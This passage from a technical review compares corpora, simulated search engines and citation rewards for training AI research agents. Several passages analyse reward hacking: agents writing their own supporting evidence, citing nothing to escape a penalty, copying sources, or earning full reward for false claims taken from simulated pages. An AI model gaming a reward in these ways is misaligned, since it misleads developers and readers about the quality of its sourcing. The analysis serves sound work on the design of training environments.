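The better retriever raised accuracy by 14 points with the same agent, questions and documents. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 14.3% to 36.8%. GPT-5 reached 59.9% with Google search over the live web, so a small corpus with a good retriever was easier for it than the whole web.

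A training environment is therefore fixed only if its retriever is fixed too. If a developer replaced BM25 with the Qwen3 model halfway through training, the search results would change even though the stored text stayed the same, and the agent's reward could rise sharply without any improvement in the agent.

Other search settings matter almost as much. GPT-4.1 answered 35.4% of the questions correctly with the Qwen3 retriever. Accuracy rose to 47.1% when a second model reordered the top 20 results, and to 43.6% when the agent could open full documents instead. To reproduce a result, another team would also need the index, the number of results, the length of each extract, any reordering model and the list of tools, in addition to the corpus and the name of the retriever.

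Adding documents also changes the results. Chen and colleagues added about 9.7 million pages from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, which made the corpus nearly 100 times larger. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25 but fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the Qwen3 retriever.

The two retrievers respond differently to added documents. BM25 estimates how rare a word is from the whole corpus, so new documents can change the order of the old ones. A vector search scores each document separately, so the old documents keep their relative order, but new ones can push them out of the top five. In either case, adding recent pages to a corpus creates a new training environment, even if all the old pages are still there.

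Chen and colleagues leave open how well an agent trained with one retriever would work with a different one. They suggest that training with a weak retriever might be harder but produce a more capable agent.

### Citations checked against marked documents

Because the students marked the evidence in advance, BrowseComp-Plus can score citations without a judge model. A program compares the documents that an answer cites with the evidence documents for the question. Citation recall is the share of the evidence documents that the answer cites. It depends on how much evidence the agent found and how much of that evidence it cited:

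citation recall = share of evidence found × share of found evidence cited

| Agent | Retriever | Evidence found | Found evidence cited | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | BM25 | 61.7% | 79.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3 | 79.0% | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| o3 | BM25 | 56.6% | 57.2% | 32.4% |
| o3 | Qwen3 | 73.2% | 59.8% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3 | 50.8% | 72.1% | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3 | 52.6% | 55.7% | 29.3% |

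GPT-5's citation recall rose by 12 points with the better retriever, even though the model cited a slightly smaller share of the evidence it found, so the whole gain came from better search. A reward based on citation recall would reward both finding evidence and citing it. A developer who wants to teach citation should also track the share of found evidence that the agent cites.

Agents can also rank differently on answer accuracy than on citation recall. The open model gpt-oss-120B answered 42.9% of questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4 answered 36.1%. The two models found similar amounts of evidence, but Opus cited more of it.

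In an August 2025 version of the study, Chen and colleagues also reported citation precision, the share of cited documents that are marked as evidence. GPT-5's precision rose from 71.8% with BM25 to 83.4% with the Qwen3 retriever. The documents and the agent were again the same, so changing the retriever can change citation scores as well as answer accuracy.

For o3 with BM25, the 2025 version of the study reports 51.0% recall and the 2026 version reports 32.4%. Only 63.5% of o3's answers contained citations, and 51.0% × 63.5% = 32.4%, so the earlier figure seems to leave out answers without citations and the later one seems to count them as zero. In training, the earlier rule would let an agent avoid a bad citation score by citing nothing.

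Checking citations against marked documents takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't test whether a document supports the claim it is cited for, because the program doesn't process the sentence next to the citation. In the bread example, an answer could cite the assistant professor's page for the publication date and still get credit.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the evidence for that question consists of three documents, and the agent cites two of them plus an unmarked page that confirms the co-author's PhD just as well. Each citation supports its claim, but precision and recall are both 2/3. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus may contain unmarked relevant documents. A reward based on these marks would push an agent to cite the annotators' sources over equally good alternatives.

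A judge could also read the cited documents and decide whether each citation supports its sentence, while the marks would show whether the agent found the expected evidence. This would bring back the judge's cost and errors, but the source text would still be fixed.

### Which corpus suits a citation reward?

| | DeepResearchGym | RetroSearch | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Broad web crawls | Pages collected around 89 tasks, plus archives | 100,195 documents around 830 questions |
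| Age of pages | 2022 for ClueWeb22; varies for FineWeb | Mostly collected when the developers created each task, up to 2025 | Collected in 2025 |
| Access | Free for research; ClueWeb22 requires a signed licence, FineWeb doesn't | Public results, but the full task set is private | Public data and code |
| Search results fixed | Yes, if the index and embedding model stay the same | No | Yes, if the retriever and its settings stay the same |
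| Supporting documents known in advance | Not for ordinary queries | For some tasks | Yes, checked by people |

DeepResearchGym has the strongest case for use in training, because an agent can try searches that its developers never expected and still get repeatable results. Its main weakness is that its pages date from 2022, so an agent trained on them can't learn to choose between an old page and a newer one that corrects it.

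BrowseComp-Plus has better evidence for each question, but extending its method would take a lot of work. The students spent about 29 minutes for every question that was kept. At that rate, marking evidence for the 9,000 questions in DR Tulu's training set would take more than 4,000 hours. Training on the 830 existing questions would also make them invalid as a test.

To make their synthetic questions, Coelho and colleagues used software that picks documents from ClueWeb22 and then has a language model write a question that requires them. One question is which engine runs an open-source strategy game that the creator of Apache Spark contributed to. The software records three supporting documents, about Databricks, Matei Zaharia and the game *0 A.D.* A program could compare an agent's citations with these documents, as in BrowseComp-Plus, without paying people to mark them.

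Such labels would be less reliable, because nobody has checked that the documents are sufficient or that the crawl contains no good alternatives. These popular subjects probably appear on many pages in ClueWeb22, so unmarked evidence could be a bigger problem than in a corpus of 100,000 documents. Coelho and colleagues recorded the supporting documents but rewarded only the final answer, so their experiment doesn't show whether a citation reward based on these labels would work.

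## Search engines simulated by language models: ZeroSearch, SSRL and Qwen-AgentWorld

In simulated search, a language model writes the search results instead of retrieving them. The agent can send any query without paying a search service, and the pages it cites don't change afterward, but its citations have no real source behind them. These systems were mostly designed to produce agents that answer questions correctly, so their results cover answer accuracy rather than citation quality.

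### How ZeroSearch trains an agent

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, replaced Google with a tuned language model during training. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model answers questions with a real search engine, and the software keeps its queries and the documents it received.
2. A judge model labels each document "useful" if it contains enough information to answer the query, and "noisy" if it doesn't.
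3. The developers fine-tune a second model, the simulator, on these examples. One word in its prompt then determines whether it writes useful or noisy documents.
4. During reinforcement learning, the agent sends its queries to the simulator, which returns five documents of about 30 words each.
5. The agent gives a short answer, and the reward measures how many words it shares with the correct one.

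The simulator's prompt also includes the question and its correct answer, because a small model may not know the answer. Training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(agent, reference model)

where x is the question, y is the rollout and r is the reward. The KL term measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from that of a reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving. The simulator's own weights don't change.

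The share of noisy documents rises during training, so that the agent learns the basic task before it has to cope with poor results. At step i of m, the probability of noisy documents is

p_i = p_s + (p_e − p_s) × (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3

where p_s and p_e are the probabilities at the start and end. For the seven-billion-parameter agents, they were 0 and 0.75. Halfway through, 4^(1/2) = 2, so the probability is 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25. Most of the increase comes late.

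Even with fixed simulator weights, the same query can return different text each time unless the developer also controls the randomness, and it is more likely to return noise late in training. For reproducible citation scores, the developer would still have to save the generated text, as DR Tulu's software does with real snippets.

### Accuracy and cost

Sun and colleagues tested all their agents with live Google search on seven sets of factual questions. The table shows average accuracy for an agent with three billion parameters, and their 2025 estimates of the cost of about 64,000 training searches.

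| Search engine in training | Accuracy with live Google | Cost of searches |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 8.8% | none |
| Simulator, 3 billion parameters | 30.5% | $17.70 |
| Simulator, 7 billion parameters | 33.5% | $35.40 |
| Simulator, 14 billion parameters | 34.5% | $70.80 |
| Google | 32.8% | $586.70 |

Agents trained with the two larger simulators did about as well as those trained with Google. Their slightly higher scores could be due to chance, but agents that had never used a real search engine in training could clearly use one afterwards.

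The evidence for gradually increasing the noise is weaker. The agent that reached 34.5% was trained with a chance of noise that rose from 0 to 25% and averaged about 10% over the run, while a version with a constant 50% chance reached 32.6%. The two agents' training therefore differed in the amount of noise as well as its timing.

The saving depends on the price of search. Sun and colleagues used the prices of the commercial service SerpAPI, about 0.9 cents per search. At the price the DR Tulu paper gives for Serper, 64,000 searches would cost about $48, less than the largest simulator costs. Simulated search would still avoid the rate limits that slowed DR Tulu's training.

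### SSRL: the agent writes its own results

Self-Search Reinforcement Learning (SSRL; Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the separate simulator by training a model to write its reasoning, queries, search results and answer as one continuous text. The search results come from the model's memory, so the training objective no longer contains an outside source of text. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct and the format is right. Training took less than a fifth as long as with ZeroSearch.

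Fan and colleagues tested whether the agents could use real search by replacing the results they had written themselves with results from Google or a local corpus. The table gives average accuracy on six question sets.

| Model | Self-written results | Up to three real searches | All searches real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2% | 41.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% |
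| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2% | 47.9% | 46.8% |

Three of the four models improved, but Llama-3.1-8B got worse. Fan and colleagues suggest that real results differed too much from the text this model had been generating for itself. Moving from simulated to real search can therefore fail even when only answers are scored.

They also reprint Sun and colleagues' Llama scores for ZeroSearch's baseline, the agents trained with a real search engine, but list the training source as Wikipedia rather than Google. If they are right, ZeroSearch beat agents trained on a fixed corpus, which is a weaker result than matching live search.

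SSRL is a poor fit for a citation reward because the agent would write both the claim and the evidence for it. It could raise its score by writing search results that support whatever it claims. Fan and colleagues leave the self-written results out of the update, which reduces the direct pressure to learn this but doesn't remove it, since the same weights produce the whole text. In ZeroSearch, the agent can influence the simulator only through its queries.

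### SearchGym: a small web of invented pages

A developer can also generate all the documents before training and put them in an ordinary search engine. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) started with a network of invented people, cities, companies and other entities. A language model wrote a Wikipedia-style page for each of the roughly 3,600 entities, and each page had its own address. For every link in the network, the software ran 15 queries and kept the link only if at least five found the right page. It then used these links to build 41,000 questions whose answers the agent could find. The documents and questions cost about $50 in total. Unlike ZeroSearch's documents, these pages stay the same throughout training.

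Zhang, He and colleagues wanted to avoid training questions that don't match their corpus. They had a language model audit the questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA that developers commonly pair with the 2018 Wikipedia corpus. It flagged 20.64% as defective:

- 12.75% had answers that change over time, such as the rank of India's economy.
- 4.71% were unclear.
- 2.82% had a wrong reference answer. One gives Indira Gandhi, who was prime minister, as India's second longest-serving chief minister.
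- 0.36% mixed languages.

An agent may lose reward for finding the right answer to such a question and gain it for guessing the wrong reference answer. This problem adds to the gaps that Zhao and colleagues found in the same corpus. However, the largest category may overstate the damage. If the question and the corpus both date from about 2018, the old answer may be the one the corpus contains. The audit didn't check the questions against the corpus.

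Zhang, He and colleagues blame these defects for the collapse of an earlier agent, Search-R1, after about 160 training steps. They compared their own run with Search-R1's published logs, so other differences between the two runs could explain the collapse.

They then tested their agent on the live web against ASearcher, which was trained with live search. Both agents used the same seven-billion-parameter base model, and a question counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded.

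| Agent | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch | Searches per question | Pages opened per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchGym | 42.7% | 49.0% | 3.71 | 0.90 |
| ASearcher, trained on the live web | 38.8% | 32.0% | 5.92 | 0.07 |

SearchGym's agent leads ASearcher by only four questions out of 103 on GAIA, but by a substantial margin on xbench-DeepSearch. The invented pages may not account for the whole lead, because SearchGym's agent also had 200 training steps on real Wikipedia questions, and the study includes no version without them. ASearcher was a released model with its own training data, so the comparison is between two whole training methods rather than two kinds of search.

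The agents also differed in how often they opened pages, which is more relevant to citations. ASearcher almost never opened a page and so relied on search snippets, while SearchGym's agent opened nearly one page per question on the live web.

### Qwen-AgentWorld: simulated and real search on WideSearch

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) studies this difference in behaviour more closely. The Qwen Team at Alibaba trained language models to predict how seven kinds of software environment, including search engines, command lines and phone apps, respond to an agent. A developer can use one of these models in place of the real environment. The team argues for this mainly on grounds of control rather than cost, because the developer can instruct the simulator to behave in ways that a real search engine rarely does.

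Search was the hardest environment to imitate. When a judge compared simulated responses with real ones, the best model scored 37.8 out of 100 on search and 68.5 on software engineering. The Qwen Team also warns that simulating a real search engine can introduce plausible false facts, which the agent may later treat as true. For training, the team therefore had the simulator describe fictional worlds.

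The developers built 1,000 of these worlds. Each has a database of 300 to 500 rows, such as a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029 with real brands and made-up models. Software runs a database query to get an answer, then a language model writes a question that leads to it. The database helps the simulator keep its pages consistent, and the agent can't answer from memory because the facts are new.

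The simulator also had instructions to write snippets that "tease information without fully answering" and to mix highly relevant results with less relevant ones on each results page. To get the full details, the agent had to call a second tool that extracts the text of a page.

The Qwen Team tested the agents on WideSearch, 200 tasks that require an agent to collect facts from the real web into a table. Item F1 combines the share of the agent's table cells that are correct with the share of the required cells that it found. Training in the fictional worlds raised item F1 from 34.0% to 50.3% for a 35-billion-parameter model and from 70.1% to 74.0% for a 397-billion-parameter model.

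The team also trained the smaller model with a live search engine and compared the two runs over their first 60 steps.

| | Simulated search | Live search |
|---|---|---|
| Item F1 on WideSearch | 50.3% | 45.6% |
| Search calls per rollout | about 5 to 3.5 | about 5 to 3.5 |
| Page-reading calls per rollout | 2.5 to 4.0 | 2.5 to 1.5 |

Both agents learned to search less. The agent trained on real snippets also learned to skip the pages, because the snippets often contained enough information, while the other agent learned to open more pages because the simulated snippets left out details.

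The 4.7-point difference in item F1 is promising evidence for simulation, but it comes from one model over a short period of training, and live search might have caught up later. The training questions must also have differed, because the fictional answers are designed to be impossible to find on the real web. Better questions could explain some of the gain. A cleaner experiment would change only the search tool, as *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) did with real documents. The Qwen Team also didn't test simulated search with ordinary snippets, so we can't tell how much the withheld details contributed to the score.

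### Why page reading could affect citations

Suppose a search for the bridge from the first section returns the snippet "Council bans lorries from Old Bridge", but the full notice bans only lorries over 7.5 tonnes. An agent that reads only the snippet might write that lorries are banned from the bridge. If the scorer checks this claim against the captured snippet, the citation gets full marks, even though a reader who opens the notice will see that the claim is too broad.

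An agent that opens the page can include the weight limit. If it doesn't, a judge with the full page can lower the claim's score. More page reading could therefore bring captured-text scores closer to what a reader would find. But it might not improve citations much, since an agent can read four pages and still cite the wrong ones. WideSearch's item F1 measures whether the cells of a table are correct, and the Qwen Team did not report whether the agents' sources supported those cells.

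It is also unclear whether the team counted page-reading calls in the training environments or in WideSearch tests. If it counted them in training, the increase may only be a response to uninformative snippets, and the agent might read less once real snippets contained the answer. SearchGym's 0.90 pages per question is better evidence that a page-reading habit can last, because it comes from live tests.

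Real pages also fail in ways that simulated pages may not. In a separate experiment on other tools, the Qwen Team had its simulator return errors and incomplete responses. A search simulator could do the same, so that an agent learns what to do when a publisher blocks the page it wants to cite.

Agents can also learn bad habits by accident from their training environment. *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) trained agents in fictional worlds built by rules, without a language model. A seven-billion-parameter model's average answer score on six sets of real Wikipedia-based questions rose from 25.5 to 48.4. But when the training questions included rare details about a person, agents learned to paste the whole question into the search box, which found the right page at once. They stopped breaking questions into steps, so they did worse on real questions.

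### What a scorer can check when the source is invented

A judge can check whether a generated document supports a claim in the usual way, but other checks lose their meaning.

| Question about the citation | Stored web page | Page written by a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text support the claim? | Yes, the scorer can check | Yes, the scorer can check |
| Did the agent receive the text? | Yes, from the rollout | Yes, from the rollout |
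| Does the source exist outside training? | Yes, at the time of capture | No, it never existed |
| Who wrote it, and when? | Often, from the page or archives | No, the simulator made up any name or date |
| Is the claim true? | Sometimes, from other sources | Only for facts the developer supplied |

Every generated document would pass DR Tulu's check that cited identifiers exist. The check would still stop the agent from inventing identifiers, but the agent couldn't learn from it whether a publication is real. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* argues more generally that only a search of the published literature can establish whether a reference exists, and that no closed training environment can perform that search.

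One of ZeroSearch's examples shows how a false claim can earn a perfect citation score. The question is who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, and the correct answer is Tom Dumoulin. A document that the simulator wrote in "useful" mode correctly puts Dumoulin second but puts Geraint Thomas, who won the race, third.

Suppose two rollouts receive this document and write the following:

- **Rollout A:** Tom Dumoulin came second and Geraint Thomas came third. Both claims cite the document.
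- **Rollout B:** Tom Dumoulin came second, citing the document, and Geraint Thomas won, with no citation.

DR Tulu's formula gives A a reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, because both of its claims have full support. B's first claim scores 1, but its second scores 0 because it needs a citation and has none, so B's reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. In a group with two rollouts of each kind, GRPO gives the false answers (A) an advantage of +1 and the true ones (B) an advantage of −1.

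ZeroSearch's own reward would be the same for A and B, since both name Dumoulin as the answer. The simulator's document had the right name because the developers put it in the prompt. Nothing kept errors out of the rest of the document, and a citation reward covers every claim an agent takes from it. GRPO then reinforces the agent's answer, including the error it repeats.

Stored web pages contain errors too, as the Wikipedia table of dukes showed, but a developer can trace such an error, correct it or compare the page with others. A simulator may put Thomas third in one rollout and first in the next, and both versions may earn the full reward.

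Fictional worlds reduce this problem, because a claim about an invented race can't contradict the result of a real one. Qwen-AgentWorld's market ranking, however, still attaches invented facts to real brands. Kabra and colleagues' worlds go furthest, because their rules determine every fact. A program could therefore check whether a claim is true within the fiction as well as whether the cited page supports it, though Kabra and colleagues rewarded only the final answer.

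### The case for training on invented sources

Faithful citation involves finding the relevant passage, claiming no more than it supports and attaching the right identifier, and an agent can practice these skills whether or not the source is real. Invented facts may even suit this practice, because the agent has to get its claims from the document. With real topics, it can write a claim from memory and then look for something to cite.

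Some evidence suggests that reading skills carry over to new material. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a model on altered versions of public documents, and its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 32.9% on tasks with fictional material and from 9.0% to 14.1% on tasks with public documents. The tasks supplied the documents, so the model didn't have to search, and the scores don't measure citations.

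An older experiment did measure citations, but it used only real documents. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) trained a model on three question sets and tested it on a fourth, ExpertQA. Reinforcement learning raised citation recall on ExpertQA from 51.3 to 56.2, while a separate measure of factual accuracy barely changed, from 83.5 to 83.9. Citation skills can therefore carry over to new questions without making the answers more accurate. None of these experiments tested whether the skills also carry over from invented sources to real ones.

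A support reward may also teach an agent to copy its sources, which DR Tulu's developers relied on rubrics to prevent. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that trained models do copy to earn such a reward, and proposed crediting only supported sentences that the model wrote itself. A developer using ZeroSearch's 30-word documents would probably need a similar rule, because an agent could copy a whole document.

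### Using generated documents as a test

Generated documents have a clearer advantage in testing, because the developer can decide what is wrong with them. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search tools of 12 systems with a simulator that writes one document per search. Separate settings control whether the source looks trustworthy, whether the document is relevant, and whether its facts are correct. The simulator bases correct documents on real evidence. The tests used 200 questions each from HotpotQA and BrowseComp-Plus.

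In one example, a credible-looking page describes Claude Debussy as a 17th-century composer who wrote only for the harpsichord. An agent that repeated this and cited the page would pass a support check. Human reviewers agreed with the intended factual label in 85.5% of their judgements, so some documents didn't match their labels.

DR Tulu, one of the systems tested, answered 59.8% of questions correctly when given good documents. This fell to 40.9% when every source looked untrustworthy but contained correct facts, mainly because more rollouts ended without a valid answer. 33.8% of its answers were wrong when every document was irrelevant, compared with 59.1% when every document was relevant but false. Most of the other systems also had more trouble with false documents than with irrelevant ones. DR Tulu's result is consistent with a citation reward that checks whether sources support a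 claim but not whether the claim is true. However, the experiment did not include a version of DR Tulu trained without that reward for comparison.

The tests also show that answering from memory can hide weak use of sources. When all the documents were false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the answers are much harder to know from memory, accuracy fell almost to zero for every system. An agent can evidently answer correctly even when its sources contradict the answer, and scoring only the answers won't detect this.

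Rousseau and colleagues scored only the answers, but their labels could also be used to test citations. A program could count how often an agent cites a document that the developer made false, irrelevant or untrustworthy. A developer could also use the labels to lower the reward for such citations in training. That would work only if the agent could recognise the fault, for example from a suspicious address or a conflict with an earlier document. DeepStress returns a single document per search, so an agent never has to choose between conflicting sources on the same results page.

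## Local and live search compared: ProMMSearchAgent, REDSearcher and related experiments

The agents trained on ClueWeb22 and on SearchGym's invented pages could both use the live web, but neither study trained a copy of its agent on live search to measure the effect of training on fixed sources. *ProMMSearchAgent* compares two copies of an agent trained with the same questions, reward and settings, one searching a local Wikipedia corpus and the other searching Google. The copy trained on Google was 1.88 percentage points more accurate, but its tool calls took 13 times as long.

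None of the experiments in this section scored citations. They show how well search skills and answer accuracy carry over to the live web, so we have to infer what happens to citations.

### A matched experiment with questions about images

The seven-billion-parameter agent answers questions about images. In one example, it must work out where an event took place from a photo of a group on an orange carpet. An image search suggests that the event was a film awards ceremony, and a text search then finds that the ceremony took place at Sony Pictures Studios in Culver City.

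| | Local training | Live training |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | English Wikipedia, October 2025 | Google, through Serper |
| What a search returns | Passages of up to 700 characters | Titles, links and snippets |
| Average accuracy after one epoch | 48.8% | about 50.7% |
| Time spent on tool calls | 457 seconds | 6,018 seconds |

The 13-fold difference applies only to tool calls. The developers give no total training time, so the whole run may have sped up by much less. If the times cover the full epoch, the local corpus saved about an hour and a half.

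The developers also describe the cost of live search as prohibitive, but it seems affordable at their own price of $0.50 per 1,000 calls. One epoch, or one pass through the training questions, has about 52,000 rollouts (6,549 questions with eight rollouts each). Two text searches per rollout would therefore cost around $52 per epoch.

The accuracy gap is small enough to be due to chance. It is an average over five test sets: FVQA-test, InfoSeek, SimpleVQA, LiveVQA and MMSearch. If all five count equally, MMSearch's 171 questions carry as much weight as LiveVQA's 2,384, and 16 more correct answers on MMSearch alone would produce the whole gap. The developers report only the average for this comparison, so we can't tell whether live training helped with LiveVQA's questions about recent news, where a Wikipedia corpus should be weakest.

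One epoch is only about 51 updates. The developers trained their final agent locally for two epochs, and it averaged about 53%. The second epoch therefore added around four points, twice the gap between local and live training. They did not train a copy with live search for two epochs, so the gap could have widened or disappeared with the longer training.

The local and live training environments were also more alike than their names suggest. Both copies used the same stored Google image search results, because live image searches were too slow and expensive. Neither copy could open web pages, so paywalls and broken pages never affected either one.

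### A reward that doesn't need the evidence

The training questions came from news sites such as CNN and the BBC, and Wikipedia probably lacks the answers to many of them. The developers expected this and designed a reward that still works when the evidence is missing:

reward = 0.7 × correct answer + 0.2 × right decision to search + 0.1 × correct format

To decide which questions need a search, they had the untrained model attempt each one eight times without tools. They labelled a question as needing search if all eight attempts failed, which happened for about 66% of the questions. During training, the agent earns the 0.2 for searching on those questions and for answering directly on the rest.

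Suppose a question needs search, but all eight rollouts get it wrong because the corpus lacks the answer. If the reward depended only on correctness, all eight would receive the same reward and GRPO would provide no learning signal. With the extra terms, and assuming every rollout has the correct format, four rollouts that searched would each receive 0.3 and four that did not search would each receive 0.1. Their advantages would be +1 and −1, respectively, so the agent would still learn to search.

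The developers credit this reward for the successful move to Google, but their results suggest that it had little effect on accuracy. Average accuracy was 52.8% with the full reward and 52.6% without its search term. The main difference was that the agent searched on nearly every question when that term was removed.

A citation reward depends on what the search returns, so gaps in a local corpus should harm citation training more than they did here.

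To test how much the search results matter, the developers also kept the agent's queries for 246 test questions the same and replaced Google's results with results from the local corpus. Accuracy was 64.1% with Google and 56.1% with the local corpus. They conclude that the agent had not adapted its queries to the local search engine. That is plausible, but Google may also simply have had more of the answers. Changing the search engine used in testing made a difference of eight percentage points, compared with less than two for changing the one used in training.

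### Published agents trained in different ways

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable to fixed sources. It compares seven-billion-parameter agents on 1,176 questions from ten test sets and finds that agents trained on static or simulated sources "consistently underperform those trained with live web access".

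| Agent | Search in training | All questions | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroSearch | Static or simulated | 18.8% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| R1-Searcher | Static or simulated | 40.8% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| Search-R1 | Static or simulated | 50.9% | 18.7% | 11.1% |
| DeepResearcher | Live | 56.6% | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| ASearcher | Live | 57.6% | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Wan and colleagues' first agent | Live | 61.4% | 26.2% | 9.6% |
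| WebSailor | Live | 66.8% | 34.0% | 12.8% |
| Wan and colleagues' best agent | Live | 71.1% | 49.2% | 17.6% |

The comparison is uncontrolled because different teams trained these agents on different questions, with different algorithms and for different lengths of time. Wan and colleagues note some of these differences. For example, DeepResearcher had 34 training steps and their own agent had 320. They write that explaining the differences among the live-trained agents is beyond the scope of their study, yet they attribute the gap between the two groups to live search.

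The best agent trained without live search scored 5.8 points lower than the weakest live-trained one, but other design choices can easily produce a gap of that size. Wan and colleagues raised their agent's score by 9.7 points while using live search throughout. They replaced a reward based on word overlap with a judge model, changed the training algorithm, selected better questions and let the agent recover from errors during testing.

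The pattern is also less consistent on the harder questions. Search-R1 beat the live-trained ASearcher on GAIA and two live-trained agents on Humanity's Last Exam. Each gap was only a couple of questions, but these results don't support the claim of a consistent disadvantage.

ZeroSearch's result looks suspiciously low. It averaged 28% on the seven simpler question sets in this test, while Sun and colleagues reported 34.5% on similar questions for a version less than half the size, also with live Google search. The agent may have handled unfamiliar tools or instructions badly, in which case its score is weak evidence about simulated search.

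The ranking is still useful as a description of agents that people can download. But only *ProMMSearchAgent* isolates the effect of the search tool, and it estimates a much smaller effect.

### From Wikipedia to Google with better questions

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, kept the training corpus fixed and changed the questions. They wanted questions that require several searches, which language models often fail to write. Their method has four steps:

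1. One agent reads a random Wikipedia document, searches for related material, and writes a question and answer that should take a set number of searches, from three to seven.
2. A second agent attempts the question four times without seeing the answer.
3. If every attempt fails, or if a successful attempt needs too few searches, the first agent receives a record of the attempts and rewrites the question.
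4. After the last round, the software discards any question that the second agent never answered correctly.

The share of questions that were both solvable and hard enough rose from 18% to 50% after three rounds of rewriting. The final check also matters for training on a fixed corpus because it removes most questions the corpus can't answer.

Xu and colleagues trained agents on the 2018 Wikipedia corpus, then tested them with Google search instead. The table gives answer accuracy for agents with seven billion parameters.

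| Training questions | GAIA | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam, search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions and HotpotQA | 14.6% | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| MuSiQue | 15.6% | 2.1% | 8.0% |
| SAGE | 24.0% | 2.6% | 7.0% |

On GAIA, the agent trained on SAGE's questions scored 8.4 points higher than the one trained on MuSiQue, an existing set of multi-step questions. Its lead was almost the same on new Wikipedia-based SAGE questions, at 38.1% accuracy to 29.6%. Skills learned on a fixed corpus can therefore carry over almost fully to live search, at least on this test. The evidence from the other two tests is much weaker. The lead on BrowseComp is about one question out of 200, and on Humanity's Last Exam the agent trained on MuSiQue did better.

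All three agents were trained on Wikipedia, so the experiment can't show whether live training would have worked better. It does show that the choice of questions can affect scores by more than the 1.88 points ProMMSearchAgent reports for the choice of search tool.

### From 15 million stored pages to live benchmarks

*OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger corpus and no reinforcement learning. The researchers combined 15 million pages from FineWeb with about 10,000 pages of evidence for 6,000 questions. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, attempted each question 16 times, using tools to search this corpus, open pages and find text in them. The researchers then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate about 55,000 attempts that reached the right answer.

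| Test | Search in testing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Fixed corpus | 20.8% | 54.8% |
| BrowseComp | Live | 10.6% | 26.3% |
| GAIA | Live | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | Live | 55.0% | 65.0% |

The first two rows are the most informative pair, because BrowseComp-Plus takes its questions from BrowseComp. Accuracy rose by 34.0 points with the fixed corpus and by 15.7 points with live search, but the live test was harder to begin with. In both cases, the trained model answered about two and a half times as many questions correctly as before. Here too, there is no copy of the model trained with live search for comparison.

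When Li, Jiang and colleagues trained the agent only on failed attempts, its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus was 55.1%, practically the same as with successful ones. The agent therefore seems to have learned mainly how to search, which is encouraging for transfer, since a good search strategy should work on any search engine. The result doesn't show that citations in the training examples can be equally careless, because fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate what it sees, including any habit of citing the wrong page.

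Without the evidence pages, the stronger model still answered 43.8% of the training questions correctly, down from 56.9%, so it must have answered many from memory or from other pages. A model trained on the resulting attempts scored 6.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, down from 20.8% before training. The missing pages may not explain the whole drop, because the experiment used only four attempts per question and the 54.8% in the comparison appears to come from the full training set. Still, selecting examples by their answers alone could teach an agent to answer without evidence.

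### Local experiments first, live training last

Developers can use different search environments at different stages of training. Chu, Wang and colleagues (*REDSearcher*, 2026) and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch Team (*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*, 2025) both used local search for early work and live search for the final reinforcement learning.

Chu, Wang and colleagues built a local environment with tens of millions of documents. It combines Wikipedia with the search results and web pages that their software saved while writing the training questions. The saved pages ensure that the evidence for each question is available, and the other documents serve as distractors. The tools accept the same commands as their live versions, so the agent doesn't have to learn new ones when it switches to them.

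They also disguised the Wikipedia addresses. A language model identifies each article's type of subject, and the software gives the article an invented address typical of that type. This stops the agent from learning to look for Wikipedia links, but it would be a problem for citation training. An agent that sees only invented addresses can't learn that a council's website is a better source on a lorry ban than an anonymous blog.

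*REDSearcher* trained its model in this environment before training it on the live web. It added a stage of practice with simulated tools and long searches of the local corpus. With this stage, the average over four live tests, measured after later fine-tuning, rose from 44.8% to 47.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from BrowseComp and its Chinese version, while the GAIA score fell by 1.7 points. The added stage also gave the model more training data and a longer context, so the local environment may not account for the whole gain. Reinforcement learning on the live web then raised the average to 51.3%.

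The Tongyi team built a simpler local environment from a 2024 copy of Wikipedia, with its own questions. They compare this environment to a wind tunnel, and used it to test changes to their version of GRPO. Once a method worked there, they trained the final agent on the real web. The agent's tool software cached results, retried failed requests and switched to a backup search service when necessary.

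Their report describes simulated environments as having "a notable sim-to-real gap" because they cover less information, but it also notes that the reward curve in the Wikipedia environment closely matches the one from the real web. These statements can both be true. Similar curves mean that the algorithm learned at a similar pace in both environments, which is what a developer needs to know when choosing an algorithm. They don't show that an agent trained on Wikipedia would perform well on the live web.

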